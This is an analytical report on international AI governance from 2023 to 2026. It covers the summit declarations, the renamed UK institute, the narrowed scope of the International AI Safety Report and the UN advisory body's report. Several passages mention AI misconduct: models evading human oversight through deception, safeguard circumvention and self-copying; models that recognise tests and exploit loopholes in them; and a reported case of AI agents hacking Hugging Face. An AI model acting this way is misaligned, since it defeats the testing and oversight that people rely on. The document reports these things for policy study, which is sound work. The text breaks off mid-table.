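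Her announcements that day covered both agendas. She presented the new US AI Safety Institute, whose published tests would mostly concern dangerous capabilities. She also said that ten philanthropic foundations had made an initial commitment of $200 million to protect workers' rights, prevent discrimination and support other public-interest work on AI. That is 20 times what Congress allowed the institute for 2024. However, the $200 million was private money, had several purposes and gave nobody power over a company or an agency.

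### Seoul and severe risks

The summit in South Korea in May 2024 produced three texts, all printed in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a short declaration and a statement on AI safety science. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement. China had signed the Bletchley Declaration but is not on either list of Seoul signatories.

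In their declaration the leaders describe safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals". They call for cooperation "to protect and promote democratic values, the rule of law and human rights" and do not mention catastrophe. Most of the text on extreme risks came from the ministers, who wrote "severe" where the Bletchley text has "catastrophic" but were much more specific about what they feared.

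They recognised two kinds of severe risk. A model might "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making or using chemical or biological weapons. It might also have a "capability or propensity to evade human oversight" by getting round safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without human permission. This is the clearest reference to loss of control in any of the summit texts, and it is fuller than the half sentence on the subject in Biden's Executive Order 14110.

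On present harms, the ministers almost repeated Harris's phrase, writing of the need to guard against "the full spectrum of AI risks". Their principles included privacy, accountability and human oversight. They also asked developers to consider their energy use and hoped the benefits of AI would be "shared equitably", including with vulnerable groups. But none of the three Seoul texts contains the words "fairness", "bias" or "discrimination", although the Bletchley governments had mentioned both fairness and bias mitigation.

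At Bletchley, the idea of inequality included AI systems treating people unfairly, but in Seoul it mostly meant that some people and countries had less access to AI than others. Both are real problems, but they need different remedies. If a biased model turns down a loan applicant, the applicant needs a way to challenge the decision, which better access to AI will not provide.

The ministers set a target date only for their work on severe risks. They planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe unless reduced. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

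### Paris and the two refusals

The French government invited more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries to its AI Action Summit. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes a change of mood from managing risk to adopting AI and attracting investment. France announced commitments worth more than €109 billion.

The final statement gave more space to present harms and inequality than to catastrophic risks. The Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) has a clause on making AI "human rights based, human-centric, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy" and another on narrowing inequalities. The signatories wanted to encourage AI that "positively shapes the future of work and labour markets", and they also mentioned gender equality, consumer protection,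 energy use and the danger of market concentration.

No clause in the statement names a catastrophic risk. The closest is a paragraph in which the signatories commend the first two summits for advancing cooperation on safety and note the voluntary commitments that companies made there. The only specific risk in that paragraph is to information integrity. The statement also omits the thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul.

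The summit's follow-up work also shifted toward AI's present effects. Nine countries launched a platform to support AI in the public interest. The signatories welcomed an observatory, with the International Energy Agency, on AI's energy use, and agreed to create a network of observatories to study its effects on jobs. These measures mostly gather information, and CSIS found few concrete actions in the statement. The statement also did not mention privacy or discrimination by name. It covered work and inequality more than Bletchley had, but still offered no help to people fired by an algorithm, a concern of the 2023 letter.

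China, India and France signed, as did most European countries. The published totals are 60 or 61 because people counted different things. The Élysée's first list has 57 countries among its 73 numbered entries, which include Estonia twice, several international organisations, and private bodies such as the AI company Hugging Face.

The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the declaration in Paris, for different reasons. The British government said it agreed with much of the text, but that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, told the BBC that it was hard to find anything in the text for the government to disagree with. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that Downing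 Street denied following the Trump administration's lead, and that Britain signed other agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

The American government declined to give its reasons, according to the Law Gazette. CSIS reports that the government objected to the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and to references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. This account is second-hand, but it fits the administration's recommendation a few months later to delete references to diversity and climate change from NIST's risk framework. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".

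People worried about catastrophic risk disliked the statement as well. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 call for a pause in AI training, urged countries not to sign. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity", objecting that it gave too little attention to frontier AI. Unions and rights groups had used the same words about Bletchley 15 months earlier, but their complaint was that it focused too much on frontier AI.

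### New Delhi

By February 2026 the event was called the "AI Impact Summit", and its declaration had moved further from both agendas. In the declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), the participants organise their aims around seven subjects, including access to AI resources, economic growth, science and skills. No clause names a catastrophic risk. The closest passage is the statement that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important".

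No clause names human rights, fairness or discrimination, and the words "risk", "safety" and "rights" do not appear. The participants write that AI can "uplift all sections of society" by giving people knowledge and services, and they note a set of guiding principles on reskilling workers. "Voluntary" appears ten times, mostly to describe platforms and principles that the participants only "take note of".

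Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counted 88 endorsements from countries and international organisations when the summit closed. The official list has since grown to 90 countries, plus the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. The table compares the five main texts. Its country totals leave out the EU and other organisations, and its Paris total comes from the first list.

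| Text | Countries | US | UK | China | Names a catastrophic risk | Names human rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Seoul Declaration, 2024 | 10 | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | 27 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Paris statement, 2025 | 57 | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 90 | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

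The first and last texts are the only ones that all three of these powers endorsed, and the last contains almost nothing that any of them would oppose. That would help explain why the US signed it. The New Delhi participants promised to respect national sovereignty, kept every programme voluntary and left out the references to diversity that had reportedly put the US off in Paris. Of the 28 original Bletchley signatories, which had warned of catastrophe in 2023, all but Nigeria and Türkiye endorsed the New Delhi text.

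The sequence of summits fits poorly with the distraction argument. If attention to catastrophic risk had been crowding out present harms, those harms should have gained attention once governments stopped discussing catastrophe. They gained some in Paris, on work and inequality, but lost it again in New Delhi, where the focus moved to economic growth and access to AI. This evidence is limited, because the four summits had different hosts and each host chose the theme. Still, the texts suggest that most governments' wish to get more AI drew more attention away from present harms than concern about extinction did.

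### The UK institute

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit. The institute grew out of Sunak's taskforce, and ministers told Parliament that it would give the public sector its own ability to test models and research safety. Companies at the summit promised to let the institute test frontier models before release, but it had no legal power to require this or to delay a launch.

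The UK institute's first remit covered both present and catastrophic risks. The government wrote that the institute would explore all the risks, "from social harms including bias and misinformation" to the most extreme, including loss of control. The institute's founding paper listed four priorities for its tests: abilities that people could misuse, effects on society, the security of the systems themselves, and loss of control.

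The institute has had far more money than its American counterpart. It started with the £100 million that Sunak had given the taskforce. The Associated Press's comparison of the two budgets implies that Britain now spends roughly $80 million a year on it. There is no public breakdown of that sum between work on societal effects and work on dangerous capabilities.

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government announced that the institute would concentrate on the most serious risks, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI, including fraud and child sexual abuse.

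The government removed the unfair treatment of groups from the remit but kept fraud and child abuse, which are also present harms. The Trump administration similarly kept measures against sexual deepfakes and AI-enabled crime while removing those on discrimination. Britain made its change days after Vance had complained in Paris about AI becoming a tool for "authoritarian censorship", which suggests it may have been following the US. Nothing public proves this, and Britain's stated concern in Paris had also been national security.

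The loss to people who suffer discrimination may have been smaller than it looks. The institute tests the most advanced general models, while the systems in the civil-society letter were mostly ordinary software for hiring, lending or policing. Like the computing thresholds in Biden's order, an institute for frontier AI would have missed most of these systems even if its remit had included bias. But the renaming did remove a public body that could have checked whether the general models now built into such software treat groups differently.

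The institute's published tests have leaned towards dangerous capabilities from early on, and it ran its joint tests with the US institute before it changed its name. Since the change, it has continued some work on AI's effects on society. In 2025 its researchers and academic colleagues published three experiments, with nearly 77,000 British participants, on how well chatbots change people's political opinions. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In December 2025 the institute published a general report on trends in frontier AI, which covers people's use of chatbots for emotional support as well as the models' biological and cyber abilities.

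### The international network of institutes

The statement on safety science that leaders signed in Seoul started an international network of similar institutes. *Key Outcomes of the AI Seoul Summit*, by the British trade association techUK, lists the network's aims as a common understanding of AI safety, aligned research, and shared standards and testing methods. The leaders suggest in the statement that members might share information about models, build evaluations together and monitor "AI harms and safety incidents". Of these activities, only the monitoring clearly covers harms that have already happened.

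When the network first met, in San Francisco in November 2024, members and foundations announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content such as deepfakes. The network's first significant funding therefore went to research on a present harm. The members also compared methods for testing advanced models, work that could help address either present or catastrophic risks.

In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name drops "safety" and "institutes", which suits members that had already changed their own names. It also describes a narrower purpose, improving the science of testing.

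The network's mandate to improve measurement is neutral on paper, since better methods help researchers studying bias as well as those studying pathogens, but its members choose what to measure. By the time the network changed its name, the British institute had given up its focus on bias and the American one was testing mainly for threats to national security. Two of the best-known members therefore had little reason to propose work on discrimination.

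## The International AI Safety Report and its narrowed scope

At Bletchley, governments also agreed to support a scientific report on the risks of frontier AI. An interim version came out in May 2024, followed by full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. The interim version and the 2025 edition covered bias, privacy and environmental damage as well as AI-aided weapons and loss of control. The 2026 edition narrowed the subject to "emerging risks" and left much of the rest to others, including a new scientific panel at the UN.

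### A report commissioned at Bletchley

The countries at the summit promised to support an "independent and inclusive" study, according to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). Britain, the summit's host, chose Yoshua Bengio to lead the study. He had signed the call for a pause in AI training seven months earlier and argued that governments could address present harms and catastrophic risks together.

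Bengio and a group of independent writers have full discretion over the content and make no policy recommendations. A panel advises them, with members nominated by about 30 countries, the EU, the UN and, since the first full edition, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Staff at the British AI institute and at Mila, the Montreal research institute where Bengio works, run the project as its secretariat.

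The UK government said that the report's guiding principles drew on bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate science for governments. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, whereas Bengio's panel gives only technical feedback, which the writers adopt where they think it appropriate. A government therefore cannot remove a finding it dislikes. Britain still has a special position, because the UK government (2025) agreed to keep providing the secretariat until the participating countries find a long-term international home for the report.

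The contributors do not all share Bengio's worries. His senior advisers on all three editions include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about losing control of AI; Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who is sceptical of predictions of catastrophe; and Alondra Nelson, who led work on the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* at the White House. According to a disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of any one of them. Narayanan had the chance to object to the chapter on loss of control, but his being listed as an adviser does not mean that he agrees with it.

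Companies had no say in the interim report because Bengio wanted to avoid conflicts of interest, and few civil-society groups had a say either. Companies and civil-society groups reviewed the later editions. The Mozilla Foundation, which had signed the civil-society letter against the Bletchley summit's agenda, reviewed both full editions. Neither list of reviewers includes a trade union, although the Trades Union Congress had helped to coordinate the letter.

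*International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) covers only general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. It attributes this limit to lack of time, and acknowledges that "narrow" AI, built for one task or a few similar ones, can lead to biased hiring decisions, car crashes and harmful medical advice. The report therefore does not cover much of the software behind the best-known cases of algorithmic discrimination, such as the Dutch tax administration's risk profiles and the American health system's spending model, which were both narrow AI.

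### Comparing the contents pages

All three editions sort risks into the same three groups. Malicious use is harm that people intentionally cause with AI, and malfunctions are harms that nobody intended. Systemic risks come from the spread of AI through society, although EU law uses "systemic risk" for large-scale harm from the most capable models.

The table gives the length of each risk chapter in pages, counted from its first page to the first page of the next chapter. It also classifies each chapter by the danger it describes. The labour chapter counts as both present and catastrophic because it ranges from the loss of some writing jobs to mass unemployment. The market concentration chapter also counts as both because a fault in one widely used model could disrupt banks or hospitals across a country.

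| Risk chapter | Danger | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake content and crime | Present | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Influence and manipulation | Both | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Cyberattacks | Both | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Catastrophic | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| Reliability | Present | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Bias | Present | 2 | 8 | none |
| Loss of control | Catastrophic | 3 | 10 | 8 |
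| Labour market | Both | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| Global AI divide | Present | 1 | 4 | none |
| Market concentration | Both | 2, with environment | 5 | none |
| Environment | Present | counted above | 11 | none |
| Privacy | Present | 1 | 5 | none |
| Copyright | Present | 2 | 5 | none |
| Human autonomy | Present | none | none | 7 |
| Total | | 22 | 87 | 51 |

In the 2026 edition, the chapter on loss of control is the longest of the eight, running from page 76 to page 84. The chapter on reliability, the everyday problem of systems that invent facts or write faulty code, runs from page 71 to page 76. In the 2025 edition, the longest risk chapter was on the environment.

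The two chapters on catastrophic risks took up 23 per cent of the risk pages in 2024, 22 per cent in 2025 and 29 per cent in 2026. The share taken up by chapters on present harms fell from 48 per cent in 2025 to 33 per cent in 2026. Six subjects lost their chapters, which together had filled 38 of the 87 pages.

The seven subjects with chapters in both full editions of the International AI Safety Report took 49 pages in 2025 and 44 in 2026. The chapters on loss of control and on biological and chemical weapons each became two pages shorter. Catastrophic risks take up a larger share of the 2026 edition only because it cut other subjects more.

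The report's coverage of remedies narrowed too. In the interim report, methods for making AI fairer and protecting privacy filled a third of the 15 pages on technical ways to reduce risk. The corresponding part of the 2025 edition still had a six-page section on privacy. The headings in the 2026 edition cover general risk management, safeguards and monitoring, open-weight models, and society's ability to absorb shocks.

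Page counts are a rough guide to emphasis. The layout changed between editions, so it is safer to compare chapters' shares of one edition than their lengths across editions. A page about a risk can also be reassuring. The interim report's chapter on dangerous science found no strong evidence that the systems of the time would help someone obtain a pathogen, and every edition says that current systems lack the abilities needed for a loss of control. Experts may need more space to explain disputed questions than settled ones. Many officials will read only the executive summary, which gives each risk about a paragraph regardless of chapter length.

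### Established harms first

*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) orders its main findings on risk by the strength of the evidence. It first lists harms that are "already well established": scams, sexual images made without consent, child sexual abuse material, biased outputs, unreliable answers and privacy violations. It then lists risks for which evidence "is gradually emerging", including large effects on employment, AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.

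This ordering implies nothing about which risks are worse. A critic who thinks extinction is far-fetched could accept it, and so could a safety researcher who thinks extinction is the most important danger. Each would also have to read about the other's concerns, because the two appear in consecutive paragraphs.

The 2025 edition describes disagreement within the second group. Some experts think such risks are decades away, while others think general-purpose AI could cause society-wide harm within a few years. Some consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and some think its probability is modest but the stakes are high enough to justify attention. These positions roughly match those of Ryan Calo and Bengio in the 2023 dispute, but both camps helped produce this report.

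In the interim report, Bengio also attributes much of the disagreement to different expectations about how fast AI will improve, what steps society will take to limit the risks, and whether those steps will work. Two experts could therefore agree about the technology and still give very different odds of disaster because one trusts governments more.

In the second full edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) changed the order and grouped the findings by type of risk. They still separated risks that are "already materialising, with documented harms" from those that are uncertain but could be severe. But bias and privacy, two of the established harms listed in 2025, were no longer among the findings.

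### How the evidence changed

Because the three editions cover some of the same risks, they show how experts' assessments moved over 21 months.

| Risk | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scams and sexual deepfakes | Relatively well documented | Established, but no reliable statistics on frequency | Well documented, but little systematic data |
| Bias | Well evidenced and unsolved | More evidence, including subtler forms | No chapter |
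| Cyberattacks | No substantial evidence that AI could automate sophisticated tasks | AI capable of low- and medium-complexity tasks | Criminals and state-linked attackers actively using AI |
| Biological weapons | No clear evidence of an advantage over the internet | AI plans sometimes better than those of experts with internet access | Several developers unable to rule out help to novices |
| Loss of control | Current systems lack the abilities | The same, with modest progress towards them | The same, but more models can recognise tests |

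The evidence on cyberattacks and biological weapons grew stronger in each edition of the report, while the assessment of scams and deepfakes hardly changed. Nobody disputed in 2024 that criminals were using AI to make scams and deepfakes, but two years later researchers still did not know how often they did so.

Annual publication was too slow to keep up with some AI developments. Work on the 2025 edition ended on 5 December 2024. Before it came out, OpenAI published results showing that its new model, o3, had passed a test of abstract reasoning that Bengio had thought was out of reach. He added a note asking people to read the risk assessments with this in mind. Two shorter updates followed in autumn 2025. The first covered new capabilities and what they meant for risk. The second covered technical safeguards and risk management, according to the Australian government's *Second key update*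 (2025).

The 2026 edition also became outdated quickly. In September 2026 the UN's scientific panel examined the hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents that summer. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* quotes Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, as saying that the three conditions for loss of control had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

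### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and his co-authors call the central difficulty for governments the "evidence dilemma". AI can improve quickly, while evidence about its risks takes time to collect. A government that acts early may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or harmful and may be hard to remove. Waiting for proof may leave people exposed, and if capabilities jump suddenly it may be too late to reduce the risk.

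Suppose that in May 2024 a government was considering a law requiring developers to test whether their models help people produce pathogens. The available studies showed no clear advantage over an internet search, so the law might have imposed costs on companies without any benefit and locked in poor tests. By February 2026, several companies had added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models gave such help. A government that had waited would have been 21 months behind. As far as anyone knows, the wait did no damage in this case, but a single successful attack could kill a great many people before officials had the evidence they were waiting for.

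One way to soften the dilemma is to decide in advance what evidence will trigger which measure. For example, a rule might require a developer to add safeguards before release if tests show that a model gives novices meaningful help with a weapon. Such a rule is not very demanding until the evidence appears. A stricter approach requires evidence that a model is safe before release, so the company bears the burden of the uncertainty.

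Both methods depend on good tests, and Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing became harder in 2025. More models can now tell a test from real use, and more exploit loopholes in the tests. A model that behaves differently when tested might never trigger the safeguard, which would leave the government unprotected.

The dilemma fits catastrophic risks much better than it fits present harms. There is already ample proof that people use AI to make sexual images of women without their consent. It is still unclear how common this is and which countermeasures work, but a government can ban the practice before it has good statistics. Waiting to act on this harm means a steady number of new victims, rather than a small chance of an enormous disaster.

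More evidence may not settle arguments about bias. The interim report describes COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, which was biased against African Americans by some measures but not by others. Mathematical results suggest that, under reasonable assumptions, no system can satisfy every definition of fairness at once, although some researchers think that practical compromises work well. A government choosing between these definitions has to make a moral judgement, however much data it collects.

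People who care most about present harms can still draw an argument from the dilemma. If weak evidence does not excuse a government from preparing for biological attacks, strong evidence gives it even less excuse for inaction on fraud or discrimination. That argument was easy to make from the 2025 edition, which covered established harms first. The 2026 edition supports it for fraud and sexual deepfakes but no longer has a chapter on discrimination.

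The International AI Safety Report also uses the dilemma to explain its narrower scope. It argues that the dilemma is "most acute where scientific understanding is thinnest", and that the report is therefore most useful there.

### The change of scope in 2026

Bengio and colleagues define emerging risks as those "that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities". They note that the Bletchley Declaration covered both safety risks at the frontier and AI's wider effects on society. Their report now concentrates on the frontier, and they want it to complement assessments of the wider effects, such as the UN panel's. They acknowledge in a footnote that this scope is narrower than in 2025, when the report "also addressed issues such as bias, environmental impacts, privacy, and copyright".

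In his foreword, Bengio gives three reasons for the narrower scope: the writers chose it after extensive consultation, rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and a narrower report fits better with the work of others. Market concentration and the global AI divide (the unequal distribution of AI research and computing power between countries) also no longer have their own chapters, though the footnote does not mention them.

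The definition of emerging risks does not fully explain which subjects stayed. Sexual deepfakes stayed, although they are hardly at the frontier. Many of the tools for making them are free or cheap and require little skill, according to passages quoted in *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns*, an article in the Kenyan newspaper The Standard. Bias was dropped, although the writers had reported only a year earlier that researchers were finding subtler forms of it in general-purpose systems. Strong evidence can't be the reason for leaving a subject out either, since AI-generated media stayed and Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence on harm from it as robust.

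The UN panel is a better explanation, because it could take over the wider social questions, but it doesn't explain why the safety report kept its chapters on labour and autonomy. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists economic effects and human autonomy among the panel's seven subjects, alongside the environment and human rights. The safety report's scope seems to reflect a practical selection, informed by consultation, that no single principle fully explains.

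Planning for the edition began in February 2025, the same month that the British institute that provides part of the secretariat was renamed and stopped focusing on bias. The timing is weak evidence that this change influenced the edition, since the writers had full control over the content.

### Was it worth narrowing?

The narrower scope brought the report closer to its original commission, a study of frontier AI. It also made the report easier to read, with the conclusion beginning on page 146 in the 2026 edition, compared with page 214 in 2025. Bengio had warned in 2024 of a trade-off between breadth and depth, and the new edition added forecasts and four scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration. Bias, privacy and copyright already had large research fields, while few other bodies were compiling the evidence on biological misuse or loss of control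 for governments.

The founding rules, however, support broad coverage. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) states that reports should aim to be comprehensive about the capabilities and risks of the AI systems within their scope. The rules define that scope by type of system, and the 2026 edition is still about general-purpose AI. Discrimination by a chatbot is a risk of such a system, so by that standard it belongs in the report.

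In his note to the interim report, Bengio said he wanted more detail on the environment and the global AI divide. The longest risk chapter in the 2025 edition was on the environment, but the 2026 edition had no chapter on either subject.

For joint framing, the loss that matters most is the coverage of connections between the two agendas. The 2025 edition explains that copyright disputes have led companies to share less information about their training data, which makes independent safety research harder. In the interim report, Bengio notes that removing toxic content and private information from training data can change which groups the data represent, and so make a model more biased. A team that studied only one agenda could easily miss these connections.

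The 2024 and 2025 editions listed bias among malfunctions, between unreliability and loss of control. This grouping matched Bengio's 2023 argument that discrimination and loss of control have a common cause. The category no longer includes bias, the better documented of the two problems.

The division of labour with the UN was also incomplete when the 2026 edition appeared. The safety report dropped its chapters on bias and the environment five months before the UN panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. The panel devoted its September report to AI agents and loss of control, so both bodies were then working on catastrophic risk, and only the UN panel still had the wider remit.

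Even so, the 2026 report keeps some of the joint framing. A third of its risk pages cover only present harms, including fraud, unreliable answers and loneliness among some users of AI companions, and another 37 per cent cover dangers that could be either present or catastrophic. Most of what it dropped concerned present harms involving rights, shared resources and unequal power. The British institute had made a similar selection when it narrowed its remit.

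The narrower scope seems reasonable for scientists who had to choose where to focus limited effort, but a loss for governments that used the report as their only summary of AI's dangers.

### Objections from inside the project

The most direct criticism appeared in the interim report itself. Panel members who still disagreed after reviewing a near-final draft could ask to have their dissenting views published, and Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, the Irish member, recorded two.

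Seoighe's first objection was that the tone was "excessively negative". Bengio had written that the future of AI was not predetermined, but Seoighe feared the language would still suggest that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers might therefore take the report less seriously. Critics who see safety research as fearmongering make a similar complaint, although Seoighe did not say the risks were imaginary.

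His second objection was about missing subjects. He wanted the next editions to assess the effects of generative AI on information, education and democracy, and to cover regulatory as well as technical remedies. He also wanted them to explain how human-rights assessments could reduce risks before anyone deploys a system, and called the absence of this explanation "a significant omission". The later editions had no chapter on human-rights assessments, and in 2026 Bengio and colleagues left human rights largely to others.

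India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, raised a milder version of the same concern in his foreword to the 2026 edition. He writes that for India and the Global South, AI safety is closely tied to inclusion and to whether institutions are ready. He also asks for fair access to computing power and data, the subject of the chapter on the global AI divide that the writers had just dropped.

The United States is the only country from the 2025 advisory panel that is not on the 2026 panel. A Commerce Department official represented it when the first full edition came out, nine days after Donald Trump returned to office. The absence fits his administration's dislike of multilateral work on AI, but the list of members alone doesn't establish the reason. As a result, the government with the most influence over the leading AI companies had no nominee on the panel for the 2026 edition.

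### What governments have done with the reports

No government has to respond to the reports, which contain no recommendations. According to the UK government's official notice about the panel, *International AI Safety Report*, panel members are expected to share and promote the findings in their own countries. Most visible government responses have been of this kind.

The British and Australian governments shared the report without committing anyone to spend money or change a law. Britain's technology department, DSIT, sent the 2025 edition to Chi Onwurah, chair of a House of Commons committee on science and technology, and described it as a scientific evidence base for policymakers around the world. The Australian government published the 2026 edition on its industry department's website and listed the Australian contributors.

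The reports were also meant to inform the summits, with mixed results. Bengio presented the interim version in Seoul in May 2024, where ministers later wrote about biological weapons and AI systems that evade human oversight. The report covers both subjects, but they were already central to the summit, so the overlap does not prove that the report changed anyone's mind. The 2025 edition appeared shortly before the Paris summit, and the 2026 edition came out the same month as the New Delhi summit. According to a press release, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the findings would inform discussions in India. Neither the Paris nor the New Delhi final statement named a catastrophic risk.

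Readers may come away from the reports with a different emphasis than the page counts suggest. The longest risk chapter in the 2026 edition was on loss of control, but when Daystar University in Kenya hosted a release of that edition, the newspaper The Standard wrote mainly about harms that AI was already causing. Much of its article covered scams, blackmail and sexual images, including those of children, followed by manipulation and cyberattacks.

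## The UN High-level Advisory Body's report, Governing AI for Humanity

The International AI Safety Report could leave AI's wider social effects to the UN partly because the UN had already studied them. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, convened a High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence just before the Bletchley summit. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, came out on 19 September 2024. The report covers present harms at length and catastrophic risks in a few paragraphs. It also discusses a third concern, that most of the world has little access to AI and little say in governing it.

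### Members and mandate

The body had 39 members from 33 countries, chosen from more than 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. They came from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and served in a personal capacity, so they did not speak for their employers.

The advisory body included people from both sides of the 2023 dispute. Jaan Tallinn had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organised the call for a pause in AI training. Abeba Birhane was known for research on racist and sexist material in training data. Mira Murati of OpenAI and Natasha Crampton of Microsoft were also members, and James Manyika of Google was one of the two chairs.

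Guterres asked for two reports. The first, due by the end of 2023, was to analyse options for governing AI internationally. The second could recommend the functions, form and timetable of a new international agency. Any recommendations would be non-binding. In the terms of reference, he told the members to avoid duplicating other forums and to respect the existing powers of the UN, governments and industry, which left little room for a strong agency.

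The final report represents a "majority consensus", and no member had to endorse every point. It has no annex of dissenting views like the one in the interim safety report, so readers cannot tell whether Tallinn wanted more on extinction or Birhane wanted more on discrimination.

### Risks sorted by who could suffer

The body calls a complete list of AI risks "a fool's errand", because the technology and its uses change too fast. It sorts risks instead by who or what is vulnerable, in four groups:

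- individuals, who may lose their dignity, health, opportunities or civil liberties;
- politics and society, including elections, the rule of law, security and groups that face discrimination;
- the economy, including concentrated power, technological dependency and the stability of banks and infrastructure;
- the environment, through AI's use of energy, water and minerals.

The International AI Safety Report sorts risks mainly by cause, separating malicious use from malfunctions, while the UN advisory body wants policymakers to ask who is at risk, where, and who should answer for the harm. In a case like the Dutch tax administration's risk profiles, someone looking for the cause finds faulty software and may stop once engineers have repaired it. The body's questions would direct attention to the families whom officials wrongly accused, and to the officials themselves.

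The method works less well for catastrophes. An engineered pandemic threatens nearly everyone, so preventing one depends much more on knowing its cause than on knowing who is vulnerable. This weakness shows in the list, where none of the 21 entries concerns only catastrophic risk. Three could plainly include a catastrophe: physical safety, national and international security, and the stability of finance and infrastructure. The body mentions weapons of mass destruction only as an example under physical safety, in a reference to people's "interaction with" chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear systems.

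The list includes autonomous weapons and bias, meaning unfair treatment of individuals or groups. The report also discusses autonomous weapons separately, and makes its firmest demands there. The body says that AI should not make decisions to kill and that governments should define which uses are unlawful. It urges governments to conclude a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, an idea that 120 UN members supported. These weapons count as both a present harm and a catastrophic risk, since a single weapon might kill a civilian by mistake and the use of many might help start a war.

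The list has no entry for loss of control. It does include "loss of human autonomy", but that phrase refers to people's say over their own lives, not their ability to stop an AI system. Elsewhere the body writes that nobody understands AI well enough to fully control its outputs, and it mentions uncontrollable systems again when it discusses a possible agency.

The main argument mentions extinction once, where the body reports meeting people who feared division, unemployment "and even extinction". A footnote in the summary cites the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement. The members say they do not know whether the optimists or the pessimists are right, and that they therefore concentrated on near-term risks and opportunities.

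### What changed after the interim report

The UN AI Advisory Body had published its interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023), nine months earlier, on 21 December 2023. It was only about 30 pages long, and the body had produced it within two months of forming, as the law professor David Kaye points out in *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2024). The interim report already looked at risks from the viewpoint of vulnerable groups and included an early version of the list.

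The largest change was in what the body wanted institutions to do. The interim report proposed seven functions, ordered from soft to hard, starting with scanning for new risks and building scientific agreement and ending with setting norms, checking compliance and holding violators to account. The final report replaced them with seven recommendations, none of which involves enforcement.

Between its interim and final reports, the body held 18 discussions with more than 500 experts and received more than 250 written submissions. The most widely supported principle was that AI governance should rest on the UN Charter, human rights law and other international commitments. Respondents also complained that the interim report said too little about how companies collect training data, and the final report includes a recommendation on data in response.

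The consultation's main message on enforcement was that governments would need to agree treaties first, and that nobody had yet made the case for enforcement powers over AI. Some respondents disagreed and asked for a new institution with "muscle and teeth". The consultation strengthened the report's material on rights and data, but it also gave the body a reason to leave out the means of enforcing it.

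### The expert survey

The body also commissioned a survey, the AI Risk Global Pulse Check, which 348 experts from 68 countries answered between 13 and 25 May 2024. Half were nationals of countries in the UN's Western group, which includes the United States. The organisers invited people from their own networks and others whom early respondents suggested. Because the sample was not random, the percentages describe only these experts.

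The main question was how concerned respondents were that harms from AI, existing or new, would become substantially more serious or widespread in the next 18 months. Overall, 71 per cent were concerned or very concerned. The organisers then asked the same question about 14 areas. The table gives the share who were concerned or very concerned about each area and classifies the area by its wording. Shares may be off by one percentage point because of rounding.

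| Area of harm | Share | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to information integrity, such as disinformation | 78% | Both |
| Use by states in armed conflict | 75% | Both |
| Inequality from unequal control of AI | 74% | Present |
| Malicious use by non-state actors, such as terrorists | 72% | Both |
| Discrimination, especially against marginalised groups | 67% | Present |
| Use by states that harms individuals, such as mass surveillance | 65% | Present |
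| Human rights violations | 61% | Present |
| Use by companies that harms customers | 61% | Present |
| Inaccurate information in critical fields, such as medicine | 58% | Present |
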